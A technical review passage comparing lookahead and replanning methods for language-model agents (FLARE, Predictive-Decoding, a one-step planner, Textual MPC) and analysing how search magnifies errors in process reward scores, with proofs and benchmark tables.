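Four methods for language models make different choices about lookahead and commitment. Wang and colleagues developed FLARE, a tree search for agents. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives Predictive-Decoding from model predictive control (MPC). Lu and colleagues' planner, published in October 2026, compares predicted outcomes one step ahead. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025)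 presents a method that revises complete drafts.

| Method | Steps simulated | Steps carried out before replanning | What serves as terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Up to 3 | 1 | A language model's opinion of the simulated path |
| Predictive-Decoding | The next step and up to 6 more | 1 | Nothing, in the basic version |
| Planner of Lu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | A language model's estimate of progress |
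| Textual MPC | The whole text | None until the final choice | Nothing, because every draft is complete |

### What a few steps of lookahead can guarantee

An agent that follows step scores can lose everything, as Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 showed. Wang and colleagues also prove that a very short lookahead is sometimes enough to prevent this.

**Proposition 3.3.** In some deterministic environments, a policy that chooses by step scores earns 0, while a lookahead policy with $k=1$ earns the highest possible total.

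*Proof.* In the environment from Proposition 3.1, the score prefers $a$, but the reward $M$ comes one move after $b$. The lookahead policy adds the reward of each candidate to the reward of the move that follows it. The totals are 0 and $M$, so it takes $b$. $\square$

Wang and colleagues overstate the result by applying it to every policy that chooses by step scores. A policy whose score ranked $b$ first would earn $M$ without lookahead. The proof shows only that each score with the wrong preference fails in an environment built for that score.

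The other result concerns a policy whose lookahead stops too early. The policy adds up the next $k$ rewards, assuming the best later actions, and counts all rewards after those as zero. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher step score.

**Proposition B.1.** Let a task have $H$ steps, let $k < H$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward for a single step. There is a deterministic environment in which the lookahead policy falls short of the best total by at least

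$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor.$$

*Proof.* Build a series of forks, each with a good and a bad branch of $k+1$ steps. The first $k$ steps of both branches pay nothing. The last step pays $R_{\max}$ on the good branch and 0 on the bad one, and both branches lead to the next fork. At every fork, the policy finds $k$ zeros on either side, so the step score decides, and it prefers the bad branch. There is room for $\lfloor (H-1)/(k+1) \rfloor$ forks, and the policy misses the reward at each. $\square$

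For a task of 101 steps and a lookahead of three, this gives 25 forks and a loss of $25R_{\max}$. With a lookahead of nine, the loss can still be $10R_{\max}$.

The two propositions define $k$ differently. In Proposition 3.3, $k$ is the number of steps after the candidate action, so $k=1$ sums two rewards, while in Proposition B.1, $k$ includes the candidate action, so $k=1$ sums only one. Under the definition in Proposition B.1, a policy with $k=1$ in the environment of Proposition 3.3 would compute a sum of zero for both actions, choose $a$ based on the score and receive no reward. The "one step of lookahead" that suffices in Proposition 3.3 is a prediction horizon of $N=2$ in control theory notation.

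Proposition B.1 depends on choosing the environment after $k$. In the environment built to defeat a three-step lookahead, a four-step lookahead collects all 25 rewards, and a three-step lookahead with an accurate terminal value would too. The proposition does not depend much on ties, since a tiny reward at the start of each bad branch would have the same effect.

The total loss can't grow in this way if the only reward is a final test result of 0 or 1. But a lookahead without a terminal value is then useless for most of the task. Until the last few steps of a 37-step run, a repair agent that simulates three steps ahead gets only zero rewards and has to choose every action by the step score alone.

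### FLARE on knowledge-graph questions

FLARE chooses each action with a small Monte Carlo tree search.

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for the current state.
2. FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. In each state, it follows the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/(N(s,a)+1)}$. Here $Q$ is the action's average result so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is 1.4, so the second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
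3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole. If a new path closely resembles one that already has a score, FLARE reuses that score.
4. FLARE averages the scores of all paths that pass through an action.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and plans again from the new state.

Formally, a path's return is the sum of the rewards inside the simulation, with no terminal value. In practice, the language model in step 3 scores the path. If the path stops short of the answer, the score has to reflect how promising the path looks, so it serves as a rough terminal value.

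Wang and colleagues compared FLARE with three simpler methods on sets of knowledge-graph questions. The single-step method follows the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps eight partial paths. Simple lookahead adds each candidate's score to the score of the greedy choice after it. For each question, the agent received a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across four language models and two agent frameworks.

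| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

FLARE improved results enough to make up for using a much smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and almost tied in the sixth. The simple lookahead was less consistent. With one of the two frameworks, it did slightly worse than beam search on GrailQA for all four models.

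FLARE simulates more paths than the simple lookahead, goes one step deeper and scores paths differently. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes produced the extra five to six points. The tasks were also short. WebQSP questions mostly require one or two links, and CWQ questions typically require two to four, so a three-step simulation often reaches the answer. The results are good evidence that lookahead helps when it covers most of the task, but they provide little evidence about a window that covers three steps out of 37.

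#### Traps and recovery

To test for myopia more directly, Wang and colleagues looked for traps at the first step of each question. A trap is a link that ranks near the top by step score but leads to a much worse position, such as one from which the agent can no longer reach the answer. Every question in the test also had a first link that was not a trap. The researchers then recorded when each method was first off every optimal path, and how often it still found the answer.

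| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The definition of a trap uses the same score that the single-step method follows, so that method's high trap rate is partly a result of the definition. The drop from 55.6% to 23.6% with the simple lookahead is more informative, because both methods use the same step scores and the lookahead only adds a second score. Beam search fell into traps more often than the single-step method but answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate alone does not predict success. Even FLARE failed to recover from about 70% of its first errors.

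Wang and colleagues also forced each method's first action. The methods performed equally well when they started with a correct link, and all of them failed when they started with a trap, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for this test. The failures are unsurprising, since many traps cut the agent off from the answer by definition. The equal performance after a correct link is stronger evidence that the differences between methods come from early choices, although the first link is a large part of a task that needs only two to four links.

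The researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Short-sighted early choices were the most common cause of failure for the single-step method and beam search. These choices were less common with FLARE, and a larger share of its failures came from looping or stopping too soon. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to limited exploration and poor stopping rules. Loops could also come from replanning with inaccurate values, as with the agent in the control-theory counterexample that postponed its job forever.

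### Replanning on household tasks

The comparison that comes closest to isolating commitment length is by Wang and colleagues, who tested each method on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation. The basic agent, ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, completed 61.3% of the tasks. The agent completed 73.5% when it used a tree search and carried out the resulting plan in full, and 77.8% when it used FLARE, which replans after every action.

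Replanning should help here if simulations are sometimes wrong, because the agent can correct its plan after a real observation. But the evidence is weak, because with 200 tasks per method, the 4.3-point difference is only about one standard error if the two results are independent. FLARE's way of scoring paths may also have contributed to its lead.

A third agent, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote out its reasoning before acting and did no tree search at run time. It completed 77.4% of tasks, 0.4 points from FLARE's score. Wang and colleagues conclude that coherent behaviour over long tasks requires explicit planning mechanisms, but on this benchmark this agent did practically as well without explicit search.

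Theory allows for this, since a policy that ranks actions by their optimal values needs no lookahead. Wang and colleagues classify the trained agent as having partial lookahead, perhaps because it can consider consequences in its written reasoning. That would preserve the claim that agents need some form of planning. It would not support the stronger claim that they need a separate planner at run time. (FLARE does have the practical advantage that it works with a model nobody has trained for the task.)

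### Predictive-Decoding

Ma and colleagues first measured how often a model's greedy solution is less probable than another solution it could have written. For each problem, they took the probability of the most probable solution they could find and subtracted the probability of the greedy one. If the difference was more than 0.01, they counted the model as myopic on that problem. By this measure, Llama-3-8B was myopic on 63% of the primary-school problems in GSM8K and 59% of the harder problems in MATH.

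On GSM8K, the model solved 65% of the problems on which it was myopic and 82% of the others. This doesn't show that myopia caused the errors. A model probably spreads its probability over more solutions when a problem is hard, so difficulty would produce both a larger gap and more mistakes. The measure also concerns how probable text is, not whether it is correct.

Predictive-Decoding tries to close the gap by sampling short continuations before each step.

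1. The model writes $K$ continuations from the current history. Each contains a candidate for the next step and up to $T_0$ further steps. For an agent, the model must also imagine what the environment would return.
2. The system calculates the model's own probability $P_k$ for each continuation and gives the continuation a weight of $e^{P_k/\tau}$.
3. It draws one continuation at random, in proportion to the weights.
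4. The agent carries out only the first step of that continuation, receives the real observation and repeats the process.

The parameter $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favour probable continuations. If two continuations have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second at $\tau = 0.05$, and 148 times the weight at $\tau = 0.01$.

The basic version uses no reward, and it has no terminal value because its weights don't account for anything after the last sampled step. The weights depend on how probable a continuation is under the model, so a plan for the wrong goal can get a high weight if the model assigns it high probability. The method can help only to the extent that bad first steps lead to less probable continuations.

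On agent tasks, it often helped. The table gives success rates within 20 steps on ALFWorld and on PDDL, a set of planning tasks. The Act agent writes actions without reasoning first.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | PDDL | Compute relative to Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Act | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct | 7.5% | 3.3% | 8.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Predictive-Decoding | 14.9% | 11.7% | 40.7 |
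| Llama-3.1-70B, Act | 19.4% | 35.0% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ReAct | 18.7% | 18.3% | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Predictive-Decoding | 44.0% | 38.3% | 52 |

The gain with the larger model was 24.6 points on ALFWorld but only 3.3 on PDDL. Predictive-Decoding used 52 times as much compute as Act, and this comparison includes no other method with a similar budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra sampling.

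Another experiment gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of lookahead. Ma and colleagues replaced the model's probability with a hand-written measure of progress. Using this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 7.5% of the ALFWorld tasks without lookahead and 13.4% when it looked six further steps ahead. On PDDL, lookahead raised the completion rate from 6.7% to 8.3%.

#### How far to look

The researchers also varied $T_0$ for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and on HumanEval, the programming benchmark.

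| Further steps sampled | HumanEval | GSM8K | Compute relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary generation) | 44.3% | 71.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 77.0% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 48.8% | 76.4% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 52.4% | 77.9% | 14.4 |
| 6 | 57.3% | 78.5% | 21.5 |

On GSM8K, most of the gain came from the first additional step, while on HumanEval success kept rising up to six steps. The right horizon therefore depends on the task, and possibly on how late in a solution mistakes show up. Longer lookahead is not always better, since *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that lookahead search generally did worse than simpler methods with the same budget.

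If the agent has so far followed a continuation it sampled earlier, Predictive-Decoding also keeps the rest of that continuation as a candidate at the next step. With eight samples per step, this raised the HumanEval result from 49.4% to 57.3%. The proof of the terminal-cost theorem similarly compares each new plan with the remainder of the old one. Keeping an old plan as a candidate gives the agent some of the benefit of commitment while leaving it free to change plans.

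#### The cost of imagined observations

When an agent looks ahead, errors in its predictions can mislead it. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate 152 partial ALFWorld runs and compared its ratings with human judgments of whether the agent was likely to succeed. The correlation was 0.13 when the model saw only the history. It rose to 0.29 when the model first imagined three more steps, and to 0.52 when the results of those steps came from the real simulation.

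Looking ahead made the ratings more accurate, but wrong predictions removed more than half of the possible improvement. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. In one case, the agent was looking for an apple, and the model predicted that it would open the fridge and find one there. On GSM8K, where no environment has to respond, looking three steps ahead lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.38.

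Predictive-Decoding can also score its sampled continuations with a process reward model, whose score at the end of the window serves as a terminal value. With Math-Shepherd as the reward model, it solved 87.9% of GSM8K problems. Choosing the highest-scoring of several complete solutions reached 85.9% with about a quarter of the generation compute. With its compute doubled, Predictive-Decoding reached 89.9%, compared with 85.5% for a tree search with the same budget.

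### Predicting one observation ahead

Lu and colleagues use a shorter window and rely more on the evaluation at its end. At each step, their planner works as follows.

1. One call to a language model analyses the situation, and a second proposes up to eight actions.
2. For each action, a language model predicts the next observation. Its prompt includes similar transitions from earlier tasks and rules drawn from past prediction errors.
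3. An evaluator compares the candidates and assigns each a cost $C$ from 0 to 100.
4. The planner gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^{-C/\lambda}$, with $\lambda = 10$.
5. A final language model receives the candidates, predictions and weights, then chooses an action or writes a new one.
6. The agent carries out that action, records what happened and starts again.

A candidate with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. In tests with Gemma-4-26B, the final model followed a highest-weighted candidate in 78% to 84% of decisions and wrote its own action in 2% to 6%.

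Only the evaluator can take later steps into account. It is instructed to assign a low cost to an action that is likely to make useful progress or reveal useful information. The planner is therefore a one-step controller that relies on a prompted terminal value. In one science task, the agent had to focus on an object before picking it up. The evaluator assigned picking it up a cost of 40 before the agent had focused on it and 10 afterwards. The evaluator had access to past experience that described focusing as a prerequisite, so the agent did not need to simulate both steps.

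Lu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the costs and $n$ the number of candidates. The expected excess cost is at most

$$\delta_{\text{sel}} + \Delta_{\text{cov}} + 2\varepsilon + \lambda \ln n.$$

The first term is the extra cost if the final model does worse than a random draw according to the weights. The second is the gap between the best candidate and the best possible action. With $\lambda = 10$ and eight candidates, the last term alone is 20.8 points on the 100-point scale, so the bound is loose even if every cost is correct. The bound also applies only to a single step, so an agent can satisfy it and still be myopic if the true costs leave out later consequences.

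The researchers tested the planner on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple experiments. Each attempt could take up to 30 steps.

| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, planner | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1% | 65.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9% | 28.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 56.7% |

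With Gemma-4-26B, the planner took 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for ReAct.

Comparing candidates explains little of the largest gain, Gemma's lead over ReAct on ALFWorld. When the planner proposed only one candidate per step, Gemma still completed 60.4% of the tasks. Proposing eight added 5.3 points, or seven tasks. The other 40 points must come from elsewhere, such as the prompts, the memory, the prediction for the single candidate or the final check of the action.

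The baseline's failures also seem to have a more specific cause than ordinary myopia. Gemma with ReAct completed 95.8% of the tasks that required moving one object, but none of the tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object or examining it under a lamp, even with five attempts at each. This sharp division suggests that the agent lacked something specific that these tasks required, perhaps knowledge of how to use certain commands.

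The costs affected the results. With $\lambda = 50$, which makes the weights much more even, the ALFWorld success rate fell from 65.7% to 53.7%, below the result with a single candidate. Extra candidates can therefore be harmful when the agent has little guidance for choosing among them. The memory of past transitions and rules raised ALFWorld success from 56.7% to 68.7% when it was the only memory in use, but lowered ScienceWorld success from 38.9% to 36.7%. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that better prediction of the next observation does not necessarily lead to more completed tasks.

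### Textual MPC

The Textual MPC method of Wang, Chen and colleagues starts from the standard MPC objective without a terminal value. A controller that followed this objective literally would ignore everything after the window, but the algorithm they tested works differently.

1. The model writes a complete draft.
2. The system divides the draft into segments, scores them and saves those above a threshold. In translation, a segment covers about three sentences.
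3. The model writes three new complete drafts, with saved segments in its prompt as guidance.
4. The system saves the good segments of the new drafts, replacing weaker ones when its store is full. It carries out steps 3 and 4 three times.
5. It returns the draft with the highest overall score among all ten.

Every draft runs to the end, so the method has no short window and needs no terminal value. Segment scores guide the revisions, but the method selects the final draft by the score of the whole text. Unusually, it chooses which segments to keep only after the draft is complete, and the model can still change them in the next draft. In an example from a Chinese novel, the translations of the first and third sentences pass the threshold, but the second does not. The next draft corrects the second sentence and also rewrites the third.

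On literary translation from Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B received the following scores from an automatic quality measure.

| Method | Into English | Into German | Into Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.36 | 88.97 | 86.28 |
| Token-level guidance (ARGS) | 63.99 | 51.97 | 43.03 |
| Best of 60 translations | 90.97 | 82.74 | 84.86 |
| Rewriting each sentence separately | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Textual MPC | 94.62 | 91.73 | 91.53 |

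The contrast between 94.62 and 63.99 is weaker evidence against short horizons than it looks, because ARGS chose individual tokens with a reward model trained on complete paragraphs, whose scores for unfinished sentences may have been meaningless. In the English translations, 31.5% of sentences under ARGS had no counterpart in the other language, compared with 10.5% without guidance and none with Textual MPC.

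The row for separate sentences shows that this task depends little on planning across segments. In that test, the model translated the whole paragraph and then rewrote each sentence on its own, which produced 81% of Textual MPC's gain over the unguided model in English, 74% in German and 78% in Russian. Sentences in a translation are therefore nearly separable, which is when choosing one segment at a time works well. They do affect one another, and Textual MPC's remaining lead may come from better coherence, but a task whose parts depend so little on each other is a poor test of long-horizon planning.

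Textual MPC also solved 61% of 500 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Another revision method, which turns scores into written criticism, solved 48%, and best-of-N did worse than Textual MPC even with 35 samples. For code, a segment means passing one more unit test. The model receives code that passes some tests and tries to write a program that passes more.

Here the same unit tests supply the reward for the search and the measure of success, so a program that passed them all but failed on other inputs would still count as a success. The comparison with best-of-N suggests that building on partly correct programs is more efficient than starting over each time. But the system can test each complete draft immediately, so no segment score has to predict an outcome dozens of steps away.

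These gains also take time. A long answer to a general question took 108 seconds with Textual MPC and 8 seconds without it.

### Drafts and irreversible actions

Until someone receives a text, its writer can change any sentence in it, and can look ahead to the end by writing a full draft. An agent, however, acts on something outside its own text. If it places an order or sends a message, finding a better plan at the next step will not undo the action.

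Ma and colleagues left some tree-search agents out of their comparison for this reason. Those agents mainly suit tasks such as answering questions or retrieving documents, where trying an action doesn't change the environment. In other tasks, an agent comparing two actions must predict the outcome of at least one, and the apple in the fridge shows how such predictions go wrong.

Frequent replanning doesn't solve this problem, because even an agent that replans after every step carries out the first step of each plan. The agent in Proposition B.1 can replan this often and still lose the reward at every fork, because it takes the wrong branch before the reward is within its lookahead. A short commitment length protects an agent only from errors that later actions can repair. To avoid other errors, the agent needs a lookahead long enough to include their consequences or a terminal value that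 accounts for them.

Some actions that look irreversible can be undone with extra steps. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a bowl but picks up a mobile phone on the way. It can carry only one object, so it gets stuck when it finds the bowl. It could have put the phone down, since placing objects is an ordinary action in ALFWorld. The agent therefore made a poor early choice and also missed a chance to recover from it.

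Software repair falls between the two cases. An agent can undo an edit, and it can try several commands in separate copies of the project and compare their real outputs, so this kind of lookahead requires time and computing power but no imagined observations. But the agent may not be able to undo publishing a package or deleting records from a shared database. A sensible agent might therefore read several files in a row without replanning, but plan carefully before each action that it can't undo. FLARE, Predictive-Decoding and the planner of Lu and colleagues replan after every action, whether or not the agent can undo it.

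## How search magnifies errors in the score

An agent that follows process rewards can also fail when its score includes the future but estimates it badly. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and the more candidates a search compares, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how PRMs can overestimate partial solutions and how aggressive optimisation at run time can exploit their errors. If this is why agents fail, a longer lookahead may not help, and a wider search could make things worse.

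### A small error that grows with length

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies systems that sample segments instead of always taking the best one. In the simplest case, the goal is to sample from the base model's distribution restricted to texts that succeed. Let $V(z)$ be the base model's chance of success after a partial text $z$. A sampler that picks the next segment $c$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(c \mid z)\,V(zc)$ samples from exactly this distribution. In practice, it has to use an estimate $\hat V$ of $V$.

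Suppose the base model writes $H$ letters, each of them a, b or c with equal probability, and a text succeeds if it contains no c. The estimate is exact unless the latest letter is an a, in which case it is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The sampler then writes an a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/2$, which is too high by about $\varepsilon/4$.

Over the whole text, the expected number of a's is too high by about $\varepsilon H/4$. In the target distribution, the number of a's has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{H}/2$. The excess is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/2$ standard deviations, so it grows with the length of the text even though no single score gets worse. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results are as follows.

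| Length $H$ | Expected number of a's in the target | Expected number with the wrong score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 10,000 letters, the two distributions hardly overlap.

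Every text in this example still succeeds, because any text with a c has a score of zero. The error reduces variety but not correctness. This matters if a user wants several different solutions, but it would not by itself make a repair agent fail.

### A score that arrives one step late

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a score error does reduce the reward. The base model writes $H$ binary digits at random, and the reward is the share of ones. The target favours high rewards, so each digit should be a 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%. Suppose the score of a partial text is the exact value of that text *without its last digit*.

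This score is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is useless for choosing the next digit. The candidates 0 and 1 differ only in the digit that the score leaves out, so they always get the same score. The sampler therefore chooses as the base model would, and its average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73.

A repair agent would have the same problem if the score of a bad edit dropped only after the next command ran the tests. The score would then reflect the quality of the previous action, not the current one. An agent that could go back a step could still use the score.

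### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues use this idea in VGB, a sampler that can delete its latest segment. From a partial text $z$, VGB works as follows.

1. Give each possible next segment $c$ the weight $\pi_{\text{base}}(c \mid z)\,\hat V(zc)$, as before.
2. Give the deletion of the latest segment the weight $\hat V(z)$. (The empty text has nothing to delete, and a complete text allows only deletion.)
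3. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise, draw one of the options in proportion to its weight.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Return the text if it is complete, and start again if it is not.

The idle steps are a technical device for the convergence proof. With the late score from the binary example, VGB deletes the last digit in 65% of its moves from a text that ends in 0, but in only 41% of its moves from a text that ends in 1. The late information therefore still affects the result.

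The final distribution is correct because the walk's weights can be made symmetric. Multiplying all the weights at $z$ by $\pi_{\text{base}}(z)$ does not change their proportions, and it makes the weights for moving from $z$ to $zc$ and back both equal to $\pi_{\text{base}}(zc)\,\hat V(zc)$. In the long run, a random walk with symmetric weights visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete text $y$ has only one connection, so its share of visits is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If $\hat V(y)$ is the true reward for complete texts, this is exactly the target distribution. Errors in the scores of partial texts affect only how long the walk takes.

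The main theorem assumes that VGB can check the true reward of a complete text, and that every partial score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the exact value. A run then takes about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and ends on a complete text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. With restarts, the total number of steps grows like $H^3$, and a modified version reduces this to $H^2$.

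The square comes from the backtracking. With an exact score, the weights for going forward add up to $V(z)$, the same as the weight for going back, so the walk is equally likely to go either way and needs about $H^2$ moves to cover a distance of $H$. This is slower than writing straight through, but faster than sampling complete texts until one succeeds. In the three-letter example with $H = 37$, about one random text in 3.3 million contains no c.

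#### What kind of accuracy the score needs

A learned score is rarely accurate for every partial text, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate on average over partial texts from the *target* distribution. The number of steps then grows like $H^5$. VGB gives most good texts a probability not too far below their target probability, though it no longer reproduces the target exactly.

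The same accuracy on average over the *base model's* texts is not enough, because the base model may almost never write the beginning of a successful text. A score can then have a tiny average error and still contain no information about those beginnings. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the average error shrinks exponentially with length, yet no algorithm that relies on the score can find the good texts. This matters for PRMs because developers commonly train them on the base policy's continuations.

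VGB also has to be able to go back, so it does not suit agents whose actions are irreversible.

#### Experiments with VGB

With trained scores on the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the target than the ordinary sampler, and its advantage grew with text length. A harder task recreated the late score, this time with a lag of one digit. Each block of four or five digits ends in a digit that depends on the sum of the others, and the text succeeds only if every block ends in 0. The outcome of a block is therefore settled one digit before its end, but the networks learned to detect a wrong final digit long before they learned to predict it. During that phase of training, VGB found successful texts faster than the ordinary sampler.

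The tests with language models were more modest. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than the ordinary sampler (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2), but the two did about equally well on the types of objects and the number of distinct tests. When the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent. These outputs are short, and most of the measures concern variety or style, so the experiments support the theory but don't show that backtracking would keep a long agent task from failing.

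*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to continuous outputs. In a two-dimensional test, the method recovered the target about equally well at every level of score error, but larger errors made it slower.

#### Many partial texts instead of one

Sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts in parallel and copies the promising ones, can also limit the damage from score errors. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with $N$ partial texts its distance from the target is at most

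$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single segment, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the error of the score. Because the method works in parallel, it needs only about $H$ rounds, while VGB needs at least $H^2$ steps. But the bound is loose. With 37 segments, $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and a perfect score, it requires about 274,000 partial texts to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

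Golowich and colleagues also find that, even if the score is always within a constant factor of the truth, any method of this kind without lookahead needs more partial texts as the horizon $H$ grows. The lower bound on the number needed grows very slowly, roughly like $\ln H/\ln\ln H$.

With $N = 32$, sequential Monte Carlo beat best-of-N on most MATH500 problems. However, a more accurate PRM was not associated with better results on mathematics, and the less accurate one often did better. The theory measures how closely a method reproduces a distribution, which is evidently not the same as how often it solves the problem.

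### Why the top score is usually too high

Most search methods for agents keep the highest-scoring candidates instead of sampling. Even an exact base-policy score can then make them keep the worse beginning, as with the small patch and the half-finished rewrite. Sampling can do better. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a text of 20 digits that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The base model writes those ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so its exact score is twice as high after a 1 as after a 0. Beam search discards every text that starts with 0, even if it keeps 512 partial texts. A sampler guided by the same score starts with 0 a third of the time and then earns the reward of 1.

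Taking the maximum of noisy scores adds its own bias. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a pool of $n$ candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's true quality is higher than that of the others by a gap $\Delta$. Each score equals the candidate's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

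The average error of a single score is zero, but the average of the *largest* error is not. Let $m = n-1$ be the number of wrong candidates and $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_m$ their errors. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j \epsilon_j]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_j \epsilon_j}\big] \le \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\epsilon_j}\big] = m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the maximum is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

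$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \epsilon_j\big] \le \frac{\ln m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Dalal and colleagues obtain the same expression from extreme value theory, as an approximation for large pools. The expression is too high for small pools. The largest of eight errors averages $1.42\sigma$, while the formula gives $2.04\sigma$.

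If this bias exceeds $\Delta$, the best-looking wrong candidate is expected to score above the right one. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool,

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their version of beam search, each of $k$ partial solutions gets $k$ continuations, so the pool has $k^2$ candidates.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Maximum useful pool $\hat n$ | Maximum useful beam width |
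|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the score therefore allows a much larger pool.

In Dalal and colleagues' model, search beyond $\hat n$ can still beat taking a single sample, although they expect it to do worse. With $\Delta/\sigma = 2$ and nine candidates, just over the limit of 8.4, the right candidate still scores highest 69% of the time, while a random choice would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy falls as the pool grows only because the model allows just one right candidate in a pool of any size. If a fixed share of candidates were right, a higher score would always be stronger evidence of being right, and a wider search would keep helping.

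Independent normal errors thus explain why the top score is inflated, but not why search would make an agent worse than no search. Search can do that only if the errors favour wrong candidates. This happens if the scores of wrong candidates vary more than those of right ones, so that most of the very highest scores belong to wrong candidates. It also happens if the score systematically rewards some flaw that a search can find.

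### Beam search on 5,975 questions

Dalal and colleagues compared two scores on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One score was perplexity, which measures how confident the model is in its own text, and the other came from the Math-Shepherd PRM. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for each beam width.

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
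|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Wider search helped with the PRM but was useless or harmful with perplexity. The declines for Llama and Mistral are at most about one and a half standard errors if the results at different widths are independent, so they are suggestive at best.

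With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, the largest tested, so the experiment never reached the decline that the theory predicts. The researchers stopped there because a single subject at that width took about a week on one processor. They inferred the useful width from the results without measuring $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the formula for $\hat n$ remains untested.

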